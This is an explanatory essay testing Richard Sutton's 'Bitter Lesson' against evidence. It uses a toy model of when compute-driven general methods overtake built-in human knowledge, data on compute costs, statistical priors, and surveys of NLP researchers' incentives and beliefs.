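# Why AI researchers build in human knowledge, and when computation overtakes it

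## Sutton's claim and what it would take to test it

People who build AI systems usually know a good deal about the task the system is for, and they can write some of that knowledge into the program. Suppose a researcher has one year and one computer and wants a stronger chess program. She can work with a grandmaster to write rules, such as that a rook belongs on an open file or that a king without pawns in front of it is in danger. Or she can spend the year on a program that starts with only the rules of chess and learns by playing against itself. The grandmaster's advice will probably make her program stronger within weeks. The learning program may still be weak at the end of the year because her computer is too slow to play enough games.

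In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and have eventually lost to people who built programs that learn. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. His essay is short, contains no data, and gives very few dates.

### The argument of the essay

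Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most researchers, he says, work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways left to improve a system. But over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", he writes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

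Sutton concedes that building in knowledge need not conflict with using more computation, since a researcher could add knowledge now and computation later. He gives three reasons why this rarely happens. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other. People become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. And built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of more computation. For example, a chess program that checks hundreds of hand-written patterns in every position has less time to look at further positions. Experiments can test this third reason because it is about the programs themselves, but the first two are about people and need other evidence.

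Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

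From these Sutton draws four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher personally.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

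Sutton ends by arguing that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. This advice is in tension with his own vision example. The networks he praises there use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every location in an image. Convolution is an idea about space and symmetry that people built in.

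Sutton has since put the lesson more modestly. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it would still hold once AI systems do the research. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next 70 years. He also said that starting from human knowledge and then scaling up doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, and that he was speculating about why.

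Readers disagree about how strong a claim Sutton was making. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. Sutton's essay contains sentences that support both. Only the soft reading can be tested against the historical record, because it is a claim about the past.

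### Search, learning, compute and inductive bias

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem able to turn any amount of compute into better performance.

Search means trying out actions in simulation before taking one. A chess program generates each legal move from the current position, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of possible positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward to find the move that leaves it best off against good replies. With twice the compute, it can examine roughly twice as many positions.

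Learning means adjusting a program's parameters, its internal numbers, until its outputs fit the data or earn more reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that combines learning with search. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The parameters start at random values. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search at every move. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Training then shifts the parameters to bring the forecast closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the moves the search rated highest. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better training examples.

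AlphaZero learned a great deal about chess. Its network had learned which moves were worth examining, so it searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the hand-tuned program it beat. Sutton accepts knowledge that a program learns for itself but objects to people supplying it.

They cannot avoid supplying some assumptions, though. A finite set of observations fits infinitely many general rules, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains, so something must make the learner pick one. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the data it observes. One of their examples is fitting a straight line to a set of points, which assumes that the data come from a line plus random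 noise. If that is right, a few points are enough. If the true relation is a curve, more points cannot reduce the error below a certain level. A more flexible learner needs more points in either case, but with enough of them it fits the curve more accurately than the line does.

This is a small example of Sutton's pattern, but it depends on a condition that his essay omits. The line stops improving because the assumption is both wrong and rigid. When the data do follow a line, nothing overtakes it. Whether built-in knowledge plateaus may therefore depend on how accurate the knowledge is and whether the learner can override it when the data contradict it.

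Inductive bias is broader than built-in knowledge. Many learning algorithms, for instance, are biased toward small parameter values, which has nothing to do with chess or speech. Built-in knowledge is the part of inductive bias that people add by hand, based on what they know about the task. A general method is one that wasn't designed for a single task and that keeps improving with more compute. Methods vary in how general they are and in how much built-in knowledge they contain.

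### Where knowledge enters a system

Most built-in knowledge lies outside hand-written rules, the obvious place to look for it. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed ways of adding prior knowledge to learning systems and found it in the training data, the structure of the model, the learning algorithm and the checks on the final output. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found more of it in the objectives and input formats of programs that learn to play Atari video games. Their examples, together with Silver and colleagues' description of Stockfish, show six places where knowledge can be built in.

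| Place | What people supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Statements for the system to follow | Stockfish's opening book, a tuned list of first moves |
| Features | Measurements that experts think matter | Scores for pawn structure and king safety in Stockfish |
| Network structure | Which parts connect, and which share parameters | Convolution in image networks |
| Training data | Selected, altered or simulated examples | Simulated street scenes in varied weather for self-driving cars |
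| Objective | The quantity that training tries to raise or lower | Atari rewards cut to the range from −1 to 1 |
| Procedure at run time | Fixed steps while the system works | Stockfish's rules for skipping unpromising moves |

Knowledge in the objective is the easiest to measure. In the form that von Rueden and colleagues give, the learner looks for the function *f* that minimises

λ₁ × (error on labelled examples) + λ₂ × (complexity of *f*) + λ₃ × (violation of known laws).

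The designer chooses the three weights. If the task is to predict conditions in a lake, the known law might be that deeper water is at least as dense as the water above it, and training penalizes a model whose predictions break this law. Setting λ₃ to zero removes this knowledge but leaves the learner otherwise unchanged, so the difference in performance shows how much the knowledge helped. An experiment that removes one part of a system in this way is called an ablation. Knowledge built into the network's structure is harder to remove because another structure has to replace it.

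Even AlphaZero, the standard example of a general method, contains some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list five pieces of it. The network's inputs and outputs have the shape of the board. The search uses the exact rules of the game to simulate moves and score finished games. The encoding of positions and moves also draws on the rules, including those for castling. The amount of randomness the program adds when it explores depends on the typical number of legal moves. Finally, games end if they exceed a maximum length, which the designers based on typical games. This is very little knowledge compared with what Stockfish contains, but perfect knowledge of the rules is a large advantage that few tasks outside games offer.

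Some built-in knowledge is so routine that researchers stop noticing it. Hessel and colleagues describe how most Atari programs shrink the screen from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84, drop the colour, stack four frames and repeat each action a fixed number of times. Somebody worked out each of these settings, and later researchers copy them without knowing how much data or time that took. A comparison that counts only machine time therefore leaves out human labour, possibly for both the general methods and those with more built-in knowledge. Rodney Brooks objects in *A Better Lesson* that general methods merely move the human ingenuity elsewhere.

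Training data is the hardest thing to classify as built-in knowledge or not. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton told Patel that these models are a way of both using massive computation and putting in lots of human knowledge. It is reasonable to count examples that a designer selects, labels or simulates for the task as built-in knowledge, and text that people wrote for other purposes as material from which a general method learns. But this line is a convention, and whether the most successful AI systems of recent years support or contradict Sutton's claim depends on where it is drawn.

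A system that specialises in one task is not in itself evidence against Sutton, because specialising is different from building in human knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson and adds that a protein-folding system will need less and less human knowledge about proteins but will still gain from training on proteins alone.

### Three claims and the evidence against each

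The essay conflates a claim about motives, one about the short term and one about the long term. Any of them could be true without the others.

Sutton claims that researchers prefer built-in knowledge because they count only the results that arrive soon, though he also mentions personal satisfaction. If short time horizons drive the choice, researchers with long and secure funding should choose general methods more often, whereas funding should make little difference if satisfaction drives it. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, leans towards satisfaction in his reply to Sutton's essay. He argues that people enjoy understanding a problem and mistake that enjoyment for evidence about the best way to attack it.

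Researchers who build in knowledge for reasons other than impatience would be evidence against this claim, and there are many candidates. Von Rueden and colleagues mention tasks with too little data, tasks where the output must obey natural laws or safety rules, and users who need to understand the model. Battaglia and colleagues observe that structure was very valuable when data and computing were expensive, which makes building it in look sensible for its time. Leslie Kaelbling, in a 2019 reply to Sutton summarised in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), asked researchers to state their objective before arguing about methods. That objective might be a practical system soon, a practical system later, or an understanding of intelligence. Building in expert knowledge is not a mistake for someone who needs a working system this year. Sutton describes researchers who built in knowledge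 and lost, but to show that researchers prefer that approach, someone would also have to count those who chose general methods from the start.

Sutton writes that built-in knowledge "always" helps in the short term. One clear case would refute this, if a fair comparison using the compute available at the time showed that adding the knowledge left the system no better or made it worse. Hessel and colleagues found such cases when they replaced hand-made Atari components with ones that adapt during training. Performance sometimes rose, though it sometimes fell. Battaglia and colleagues warn that a bias can hurt when it does not match the task. A more useful claim to test is that built-in knowledge usually helps, and by a useful amount. Published papers will overstate the benefit, because researchers seldom write up expert rules that did nothing.

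The long-term claim has three parts, and each needs different evidence. The first is that systems with built-in knowledge plateau, meaning their performance stops rising as compute grows. A system rich in human knowledge that kept improving over many increases in compute would count against this. The second is that a general method overtakes them. The evidence against this would be a knowledge-based system that kept its lead over the same increases, or a lasting win for systems that combine both approaches. The third is that built-in knowledge inhibits progress, which depends on what a field would have achieved without it. That cannot be observed, so the best available evidence is indirect, such as a field that adopted a general method late although the computers and the ideas were ready. A plateau alone does not show this harm, since a system can stop improving without slowing other research.

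Sutton's long-term claim is almost impossible to disprove as written because it sets no date. Whenever built-in knowledge succeeds, a defender can say that computation will overtake it later. Nielsen asks whether Sutton's "ultimately" means 5 years, 20 or 100, and points out that the answer determines what anyone should do in the next decade. The timescales implied in the essay range from slightly longer than one research project to 20 years, the lag between computer chess and computer Go.

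The choice of cases also shields the claim from counterexamples. Gary Marcus, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), objects that Sutton's examples all come from closed-ended domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. Nielsen adds that people tend to stop calling a problem AI once human understanding has solved it. He gives the example of integer factorisation, where he judges that better algorithms from human insight had brought far larger gains than faster chips. Either side can also claim a winning system that mixes the two approaches. Deep Blue, for example, which beat the chess champion in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second and evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many of them from chess experts.

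A testable version of Sutton's claim has to specify in advance the task, the amount of compute or the date, and which parts count as built-in knowledge. For the researcher with her one computer, the claim might be that with a thousand times the compute, a self-taught program given only the rules of chess will beat the best program that also contains the grandmaster's advice, when both run on the same hardware.

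## A simple model of the choice

A toy model makes Sutton's argument precise enough to check. Its numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Let C be the compute a researcher can afford, in units of today's budget, so that C is 1 today. For the chess researcher, one unit is a year's use of her computer. Error is any measure of how badly the finished program does, such as the share of test positions in which it picks a poor move. The two programs she could build have these errors:

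- with the grandmaster's knowledge: 0.10 + 0.20 × C^−0.3
- with the general method: 0.60 × C^−0.3

The factor C^−0.3 is a power law that roughly halves each time compute grows tenfold. Power laws are a reasonable choice for learning systems. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that error followed a power law in every domain it tested as training data grew. The 0.10 is the plateau. It represents the mistakes in the grandmaster's advice, which the program keeps making however fast its computer is.

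| Compute (C) | Error with built-in knowledge | Error of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The two errors are equal when C^0.3 = 4, so the crossover is at about 100 units of compute. If the compute available to the researcher grows by a factor of 4 each year, she reaches the crossover in about 3.3 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, she needs almost 14 years.

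Researchers work to shorter timescales than that. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted full-paper submissions until 6 May 2026 and announced its decisions on 24 September, so review alone took four and a half months. US doctorates in computer and information science took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to 2024 figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The average research grant from the US National Science Foundation lasts 3.1 years across all its fields (NSF, 2023). The European Research Council's Starting Grants fund early-career researchers for up to five years (ERC, 2026).

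At the fast rate, the general method takes the lead just after an average NSF grant ends and a little past the middle of a doctorate. This fits Sutton's description of a time slightly longer than a typical research project. At the slow rate, the general method takes more than four times the length of an average NSF grant to get ahead.

The choice also depends on how the researcher counts results over her time horizon. If she cares only about the error on the last day, the general method is better whenever her horizon is longer than 3.3 years (at the fast rate). But if she has to use the system every year, can't change methods, and weights each year's errors equally, the general method has to make up for its bad early years. Its average error becomes lower only after about 9 years at the fast rate, or 39 at the slow rate. So someone who runs a working system can look quite far ahead and still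 do better with built-in knowledge.

All these dates depend on the invented numbers, though less than one might expect. If the plateau is 0.02 instead of 0.10, with today's error still at 0.30, the crossover moves from 100 units of compute to about 10,000. Because compute grows fourfold each year, the wait only doubles, to 6.7 years.

Nothing in the model so far shows that building in knowledge is a mistake. A researcher who could switch methods easily would use the grandmaster's rules until the crossover, then drop them and lose nothing. The long-run loss has to come from the difficulty of switching, so Sutton's points about time and psychological commitment matter here. The model also assumes that the general method is ready and lacks only compute. In practice, somebody has to develop it while it is still clearly the worse method, or researchers will have nothing to switch to at the crossover.

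### How fast affordable compute grows

A researcher can afford more compute when calculations get cheaper or when her budget grows. Sutton attributes the lesson to cheaper calculations, and a group with a fixed budget can get more compute only this way.

Higher spending currently contributes much more to the growth of training compute than cheaper computation does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. This implies that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which agrees with an older Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors (GPUs) typical of machine-learning research. For AI chips bought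 between early 2023 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI measured a somewhat faster improvement of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%).

Putting these rates into the model gives the following dates.

| Budget | Price of computation | Growth in compute per year | Years to the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as at the frontier | Falls | 5 times | 2.9 |
| Grows as at the frontier | Stays fixed | 3.5 times | 3.7 |
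| Stays fixed | Falls | 1.49 times | 11.6 |

In this example, the cause Sutton names is too slow for his timescale. Falling prices alone take almost 12 years to bring the crossover, and only rising spending brings it close to the length of a project. If the crossover were at 5 units of compute instead of 100, falling prices would reach it in four years. But where the general method needs a hundredfold increase in compute, it can overtake within a few years only if somebody decides to spend more.

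A few companies are doing so. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November estimate that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Growth across the industry is slower. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which would put the crossover five years away. Spending may not keep rising this fast.

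The price trend is also less smooth than Sutton's "exponentially falling cost" suggests. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The crossover in the model would take 79 years at 6% a year and under seven if performance per dollar doubled annually. Epoch AI's figures use purchase prices and peak speeds from specification sheets. They price the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

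Renting chips has recently become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A group renting on a fixed budget could afford 28% less compute in March than five months earlier. By mid-October 2026 a different index, based on transactions, stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For a group on a fixed budget, C had fallen below 1, and in the model the lead of built-in knowledge had grown.

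Suppose two students start a doctorate on the same day, and each can either build in knowledge or use a general method. The first has a fixed budget and buys chips as they get cheaper. After 5.7 years she can afford almost 10 times today's compute, and her error is 0.20 with built-in knowledge and 0.30 with the general method. The second works somewhere that keeps pace with the frontier. After the same time he can afford nearly 10,000 times today's compute, and his error is 0.11 with built-in knowledge and 0.04 with the general method. The first student should therefore build in knowledge and the second should use the general method, even if they are equally patient.

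### A head start alone never loses

The curves cross in this model only because the error with built-in knowledge plateaus. Suppose instead that the grandmaster's advice is incomplete, but compute can correct any errors in it, so that the error with built-in knowledge is 0.30 × C^−0.3. The general method's error is still 0.60 × C^−0.3, which is twice as high at every level of compute, so the curves never cross.

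The knowledge-based program's advantage is equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute. To match it, the general method needs k times as much compute, where k^0.3 = 2, so k is about 10. If compute grows fourfold each year, the general method always reaches a given error about 1.7 years after the knowledge-based program.

A hundredfold increase in compute does not erase a tenfold advantage, because the knowledge-based program gets the increase too. The difference in error does shrink, from 0.30 today to about 0.08 at 100 units and 0.02 at 10,000. A researcher might reasonably decide at that point that the grandmaster's time is no longer worth paying for. But the money saved grows with the compute bill. Cutting the bill by nine tenths saves $900 for someone spending $1,000 and $900 million for someone spending $1 billion.

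Built-in knowledge loses in the long run only if it has some further defect. Its error might stop falling as computation grows, or fall more slowly than the general method's. For example, if the error with built-in knowledge is 0.30 × C^−0.2, it keeps falling forever, but the general method overtakes it at about 1,000 units of computation. Reaching that level takes 5 years if computation grows fourfold each year, and 17 years if the budget is fixed and prices fall at the recent rate.

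The remaining possibility is Sutton's point that knowledge complicates a method and makes it harder to scale. This produces a crossover only if the difficulty grows with compute. Suppose checking the grandmaster's patterns makes the program ten times slower per position. This cancels the tenfold head start, so the two programs stay level at every budget. A constant slowdown can make the knowledge useless from the start, but it can't turn an early lead into a later defeat. Now suppose the pattern-checking code can't use more than 10 units of compute. Its error stops falling at 0.15, and the general method passes it at about 100 units. A graph of performance would look the same as if the advice were wrong, but here she could rewrite the code and keep the advice.

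The general method must also not level off at too high an error. If it ran short of training data and levelled off at 0.12, it would never overtake a program that levels off at 0.10.

Two results give some evidence about which of these cases is typical, and neither suggests a crossover. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found that better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper, which is a head start in the model's terms. This is only weak evidence about expert rules, because not every improvement in design comes from knowledge of the task. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, cites measurements by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. In those measurements, the steepness depended on the design, and the networks with built-in physical symmetries kept their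 advantage as scale grew.

### Knowledge that fades and knowledge that stays

Statisticians can describe exactly how much an assumption counts relative to the evidence. They express the assumption as a prior, which is a probability distribution describing a belief about some quantity before seeing the data. In simple cases, a prior counts as much as a definite number of observations, n0. As *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) explains, the estimate after n real observations is a weighted average in which the prior has weight n0/(n0 + n) and the data have weight n/(n0 + n).

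Suppose, ignoring draws, that the grandmaster believes White wins 60% of games with a certain opening, and holds this belief as firmly as if he had watched 20 games. The true figure is 50%. After 20 real games, the belief and the data count equally, so the estimate averages 55%. After 180 games it averages 51%, and after 1,980 games it averages 50.1%.

So a prior that the learner can revise helps less than a head start, because it adds a fixed number of observations instead of multiplying them. A prior worth 20 games doubles a collection of 20 games but adds only 1% to a collection of 2,000. As the data grow, the programs with and without the prior converge, and neither overtakes the other by a meaningful margin.

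A wrong prior can still do harm along the way if it is too confident. When the true chance is about one half, a prior that is off by δ reduces the expected squared error as long as

δ² < 0.25 × (1/n + 2/n0).

The grandmaster's belief is off by 0.10, so δ² is 0.01. With n0 = 20, the right-hand side is always above 0.025, so his mistaken belief helps at every sample size, because it reduces the estimate's variance by more than the squared bias it adds. With n0 = 200, the belief helps for the first 33 games and hurts after that, though by less and less as games accumulate. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) found the same pattern in simulated hypothesis tests. A stronger prior was worth more observations when it roughly agreed with the data, but did more damage when the conflict was large. A prior's strength can be hard to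 judge. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) shows that in models with many linked parameters, a prior can be worth a different number of observations than the designer wrote into it.

A hard constraint is equivalent to a prior based on infinitely many observations. If the program's code fixes White's chances at 60%, the weight on that belief is always 1, and the estimate stays 10 points off even after a million games, which produces the same plateau as before. If the fixed value is correct, the constraint never makes the program less accurate, although it may still make it slower.

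Building in correct constraints can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs. One such constraint is a symmetry, a change to the input that leaves the right answer unchanged. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied the gain from symmetries in kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new case and the training examples. They proved that building in a finite set of symmetries is equivalent to multiplying the number of examples by the number of symmetries. A square board that players can turn or mirror without affecting the game has eight symmetries, so this head start makes 1,000 examples as useful as 8,000. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) had found a gain that approaches the same size as data accumulate. It also showed that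 the number of symmetries, and with it the gain, can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, help more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka showed that they reduce the effective number of dimensions of the problem, so the error falls faster as data grow. The advantage of building in knowledge then grows with scale, the opposite of what Sutton predicts. The proofs assume that the symmetry holds exactly, as it does for some facts in physics and geometry but for very little of what a chess expert knows. Sutton's argument applies most strongly to approximate advice coded as a fixed rule, such as a constant bonus for every rook on an open file.

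A prior loses influence as data accumulates, so more compute reduces its influence only if that compute produces data. In chess it does, because a faster computer can generate more games by playing itself. A faster computer doesn't produce new measurements of a lake or of patients with a rare disease, so the prior keeps most of its weight there. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) extends this to settings where the source of the data changes over time. It argues that Sutton's lesson assumes unlimited data from a stable source, and that good priors beat brute force when those conditions don't hold. In the formula, n never gets large because old observations stop counting. The paper supports this claim more by argument than by measurement, and an expert's knowledge can also go out of date when the source changes.

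### Waiting for a faster computer

The researcher has one more option, which is to do nothing yet. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this pays. They were at an observatory in Arizona, and the paper is half a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, one version of Moore's law. A calculation that would take N months on today's computer then finishes after

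s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

if the researcher waits s months before buying a computer and starting. Waiting delays the start but shortens the run. For any calculation of less than about 26 months, the best choice is to start now. For longer ones, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the calculation always takes 26 months. For example, a job of 41.2 months should begin after a year's holiday. It will then finish 3.25 months sooner than if the researcher had started at once.

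The 26-month threshold is the time computers take to become e (about 2.72) times as fast, so it depends on the rate of progress. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the threshold is about 30 months. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to training frontier language models, but includes progress in algorithms as well as hardware. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, it is better to start later than to train for more than about 8.6 months (90% confidence interval: 6 to 14 months). Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027.

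The chess researcher needs about 100 units of compute to reach the crossover with the general method. That would take about 100 years on her present computer. With computing power growing 49% a year, the rule recommends that she wait a little over nine years and then compute for two and a half.

Some scientists have taken the argument seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the oscillations of stars, cites the 26-month rule when discussing what computer to build next. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the project finished its own parallel machine. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation, uses nearly the same formula in a section on when not to compute. It notes that many problems are just beyond what current machines can handle, and that Moore's law will eventually fail.

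The rule suits a calculation that is already fully specified. In research on a general method, the researcher learns from each run what to try next, and she would learn nothing by waiting nine years. A better-funded rival might also reach the crossover first. If prices fall at the same rate for everyone, a rival with ten times her budget gets there in under six years, while she needs almost twelve.

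Her career would probably suffer long before that. *Simulations* attributes computing too early partly to vanity, as scientists compete to impress their peers with the largest or longest simulation yet, although such records are soon broken and usually have little scientific impact. But a researcher without vanity needs publications too. The Lamarr Institute's *Slow Science* describes heavy pressure to publish in machine learning, where conference deadlines are usually about two months apart. Money is also scarce. The ERC funded only 8.8% of the 4,807 proposals it received for its 2026 Starting Grants, and the NSF funded 27% of research proposals in 2022. A researcher who spent her last grant waiting for faster chips would have nothing to show whoever decides on the next one, whereas the grandmaster's rules could have given her a stronger chess program in the first year.

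## What researchers say about incentives, scaling and access to computers

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, describe much the same pressure to publish. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 of them, each about an hour long, held between November 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many interviewees were thinking about a sudden change in their field.

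The interviewers chose people from different career stages, employers and research areas, then asked each of them to recommend others, so the 26 were not a random sample. Of those approached, 82% agreed to take part. About two thirds worked at universities and the rest in industry, and only one worked outside the United States. Everyone had published at least three papers in the field, so the sample consists of people who did reasonably well under the field's incentives. It excludes anyone who spent a doctorate on a slow method that failed and left before publishing three papers.

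The researchers first labelled passages of the transcripts independently, using whatever concepts seemed to fit. They then agreed on a common list of labels, which a colleague who had not been at the interview applied. When new themes turned up, they revised the list and labelled the transcripts again. This guards against relying on one interviewer's reading of a conversation, but it can't show how common a view is among researchers at large. The planned questions covered promising directions, funding, computing and project length. None was about building in human knowledge, so the interviews offer only indirect evidence about that choice.

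### Quick papers and slow ones

Interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. It starts when an influential paper introduces a method and other researchers rush to apply it to one task after another. Gururaja and colleagues call this the "exploit" phase, a reinforcement learning term for using what already works. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, set off such a rush. Researchers could fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a new task, and expect a good score.

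Most interviewees gave this work low status, but they said people do it because the ideas are obvious and the chance of success is high. One interviewee joked that their exploit papers were their most cited. Others had written such papers early in their careers in case their riskier, longer projects failed. After a while the easy applications run out, and researchers turn to exploring. They look for the method's flaws, try to make it more efficient or design new architectures, until one of these efforts starts the next cycle. One mid-career researcher now preferred exploring and left "pushing numbers" to graduate students.

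Researchers compare their systems by their scores on shared tests called benchmarks. One interviewee said that the typical paper has to "get another 2%" on the current best score. A general method that needs faster computers than are available can't show such an improvement. Some interviewees complained that after DARPA, the US defence research agency, made measured results a condition of its grants, ideas that did not score well right away went unfunded, and neural networks stayed out of favour until 2011.

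This fits Sutton's account of short time horizons quite well. But other interviewees praised benchmarks because they thought measurement got the field to drop techniques that people liked for their elegance even though they performed worse. Sutton complains about this kind of attachment, and here the pressure for quick results helped to break it. A benchmark favors whichever method scores higher now, both before and after computation overtakes built-in human knowledge.

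Reviewers may add to the pressure. One interviewee made the strong claim that researchers who break with the current paradigm get bad reviews, and that bad reviews are now fatal. Far more interviewees worried that the field had grown so fast that inexperienced people did most of the reviewing. They added that junior researchers under pressure to publish keep to familiar methods because unfamiliar ones take longer to get going. This protects whatever method is current, so reviewers might have objected to a statistical system without grammar in 1990 and to a grammar without a neural network in 2022.

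### Scaling as the safe option

Interviewees disagreed about whether scaling up language models is exploiting or exploring. Several firmly classed it as easy work and described it as a reliable recipe in which more resources produce more useful behaviour. One said it was very simple for anyone with the GPUs. Another thought scaling was a good way to find out what is possible but a bad way to reach the field's goals, since somebody would still have to find an efficient method. A minority gave scaling higher status because of the engineering that large training runs require and the abilities that had surprised everyone.

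If the first group is right, an impatient researcher in 2022 would have picked the general method, because shared software and ready-made models had made it very easy to use. Interviewees said that new students used to need six months before they could start on research and now needed a few weeks, and that some students matched the best published results within an hour. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT, one of these ready-made models.

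Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term therefore depends on who pays for the computation. In his examples, a researcher has to wait until she can afford enough computation. Once a company has trained a general model and released it for free, she benefits from that computation immediately. She can still add her own knowledge, but it has to improve on a much stronger model.

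### What language researchers believed in 2022

Interviews with 26 people can't show how common an opinion is among their colleagues. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. Its results cover 327 active authors, defined as people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The researchers counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so about 5% of them answered.

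The sample leaned towards Americans and academics. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Most respondents (73%) worked at universities. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, where arguments about scaling were common.

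Respondents marked each statement on a four-point scale from agree to disagree. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. The figures below count weak agreement as agreement and leave out people who took no side.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques, scaled up with resources that could exist this century, will practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
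| Explicit structure from linguistic theory will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |
| Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 32–39% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

The guesses for the two statements about built-in knowledge appear as ranges because Michael and colleagues give the gap only as a range, 12 to 19 percentage points.

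Michael and colleagues present the first statement as a strong version of Sutton's lesson, and conclude that the field accepted the lesson far less than it thought. But the statement is that *established* techniques will be enough, which is much stronger than anything Sutton needs. He recommends general methods whether or not anyone has invented them yet, so someone could accept his whole essay and still reject the statement. At least a third of those who took sides seem to have rejected the scaling statement without agreeing that linguistic structure is necessary. Some of them may have expected a new general method.

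The answers about linguistic structure and expert biases are more useful for judging motives. These statements concern what will be *necessary*, and the scaling statement allowed for all the computers that could exist this century. Half the respondents still expected built-in knowledge to be needed for something important. They may have been wrong, but a short time horizon does not explain a belief about the long run, and even a patient researcher who held this belief could build in linguistic structure. Nielsen's suggestion that people mistake the enjoyment of understanding for evidence would explain the belief better, as would an honest difference of opinion about language.

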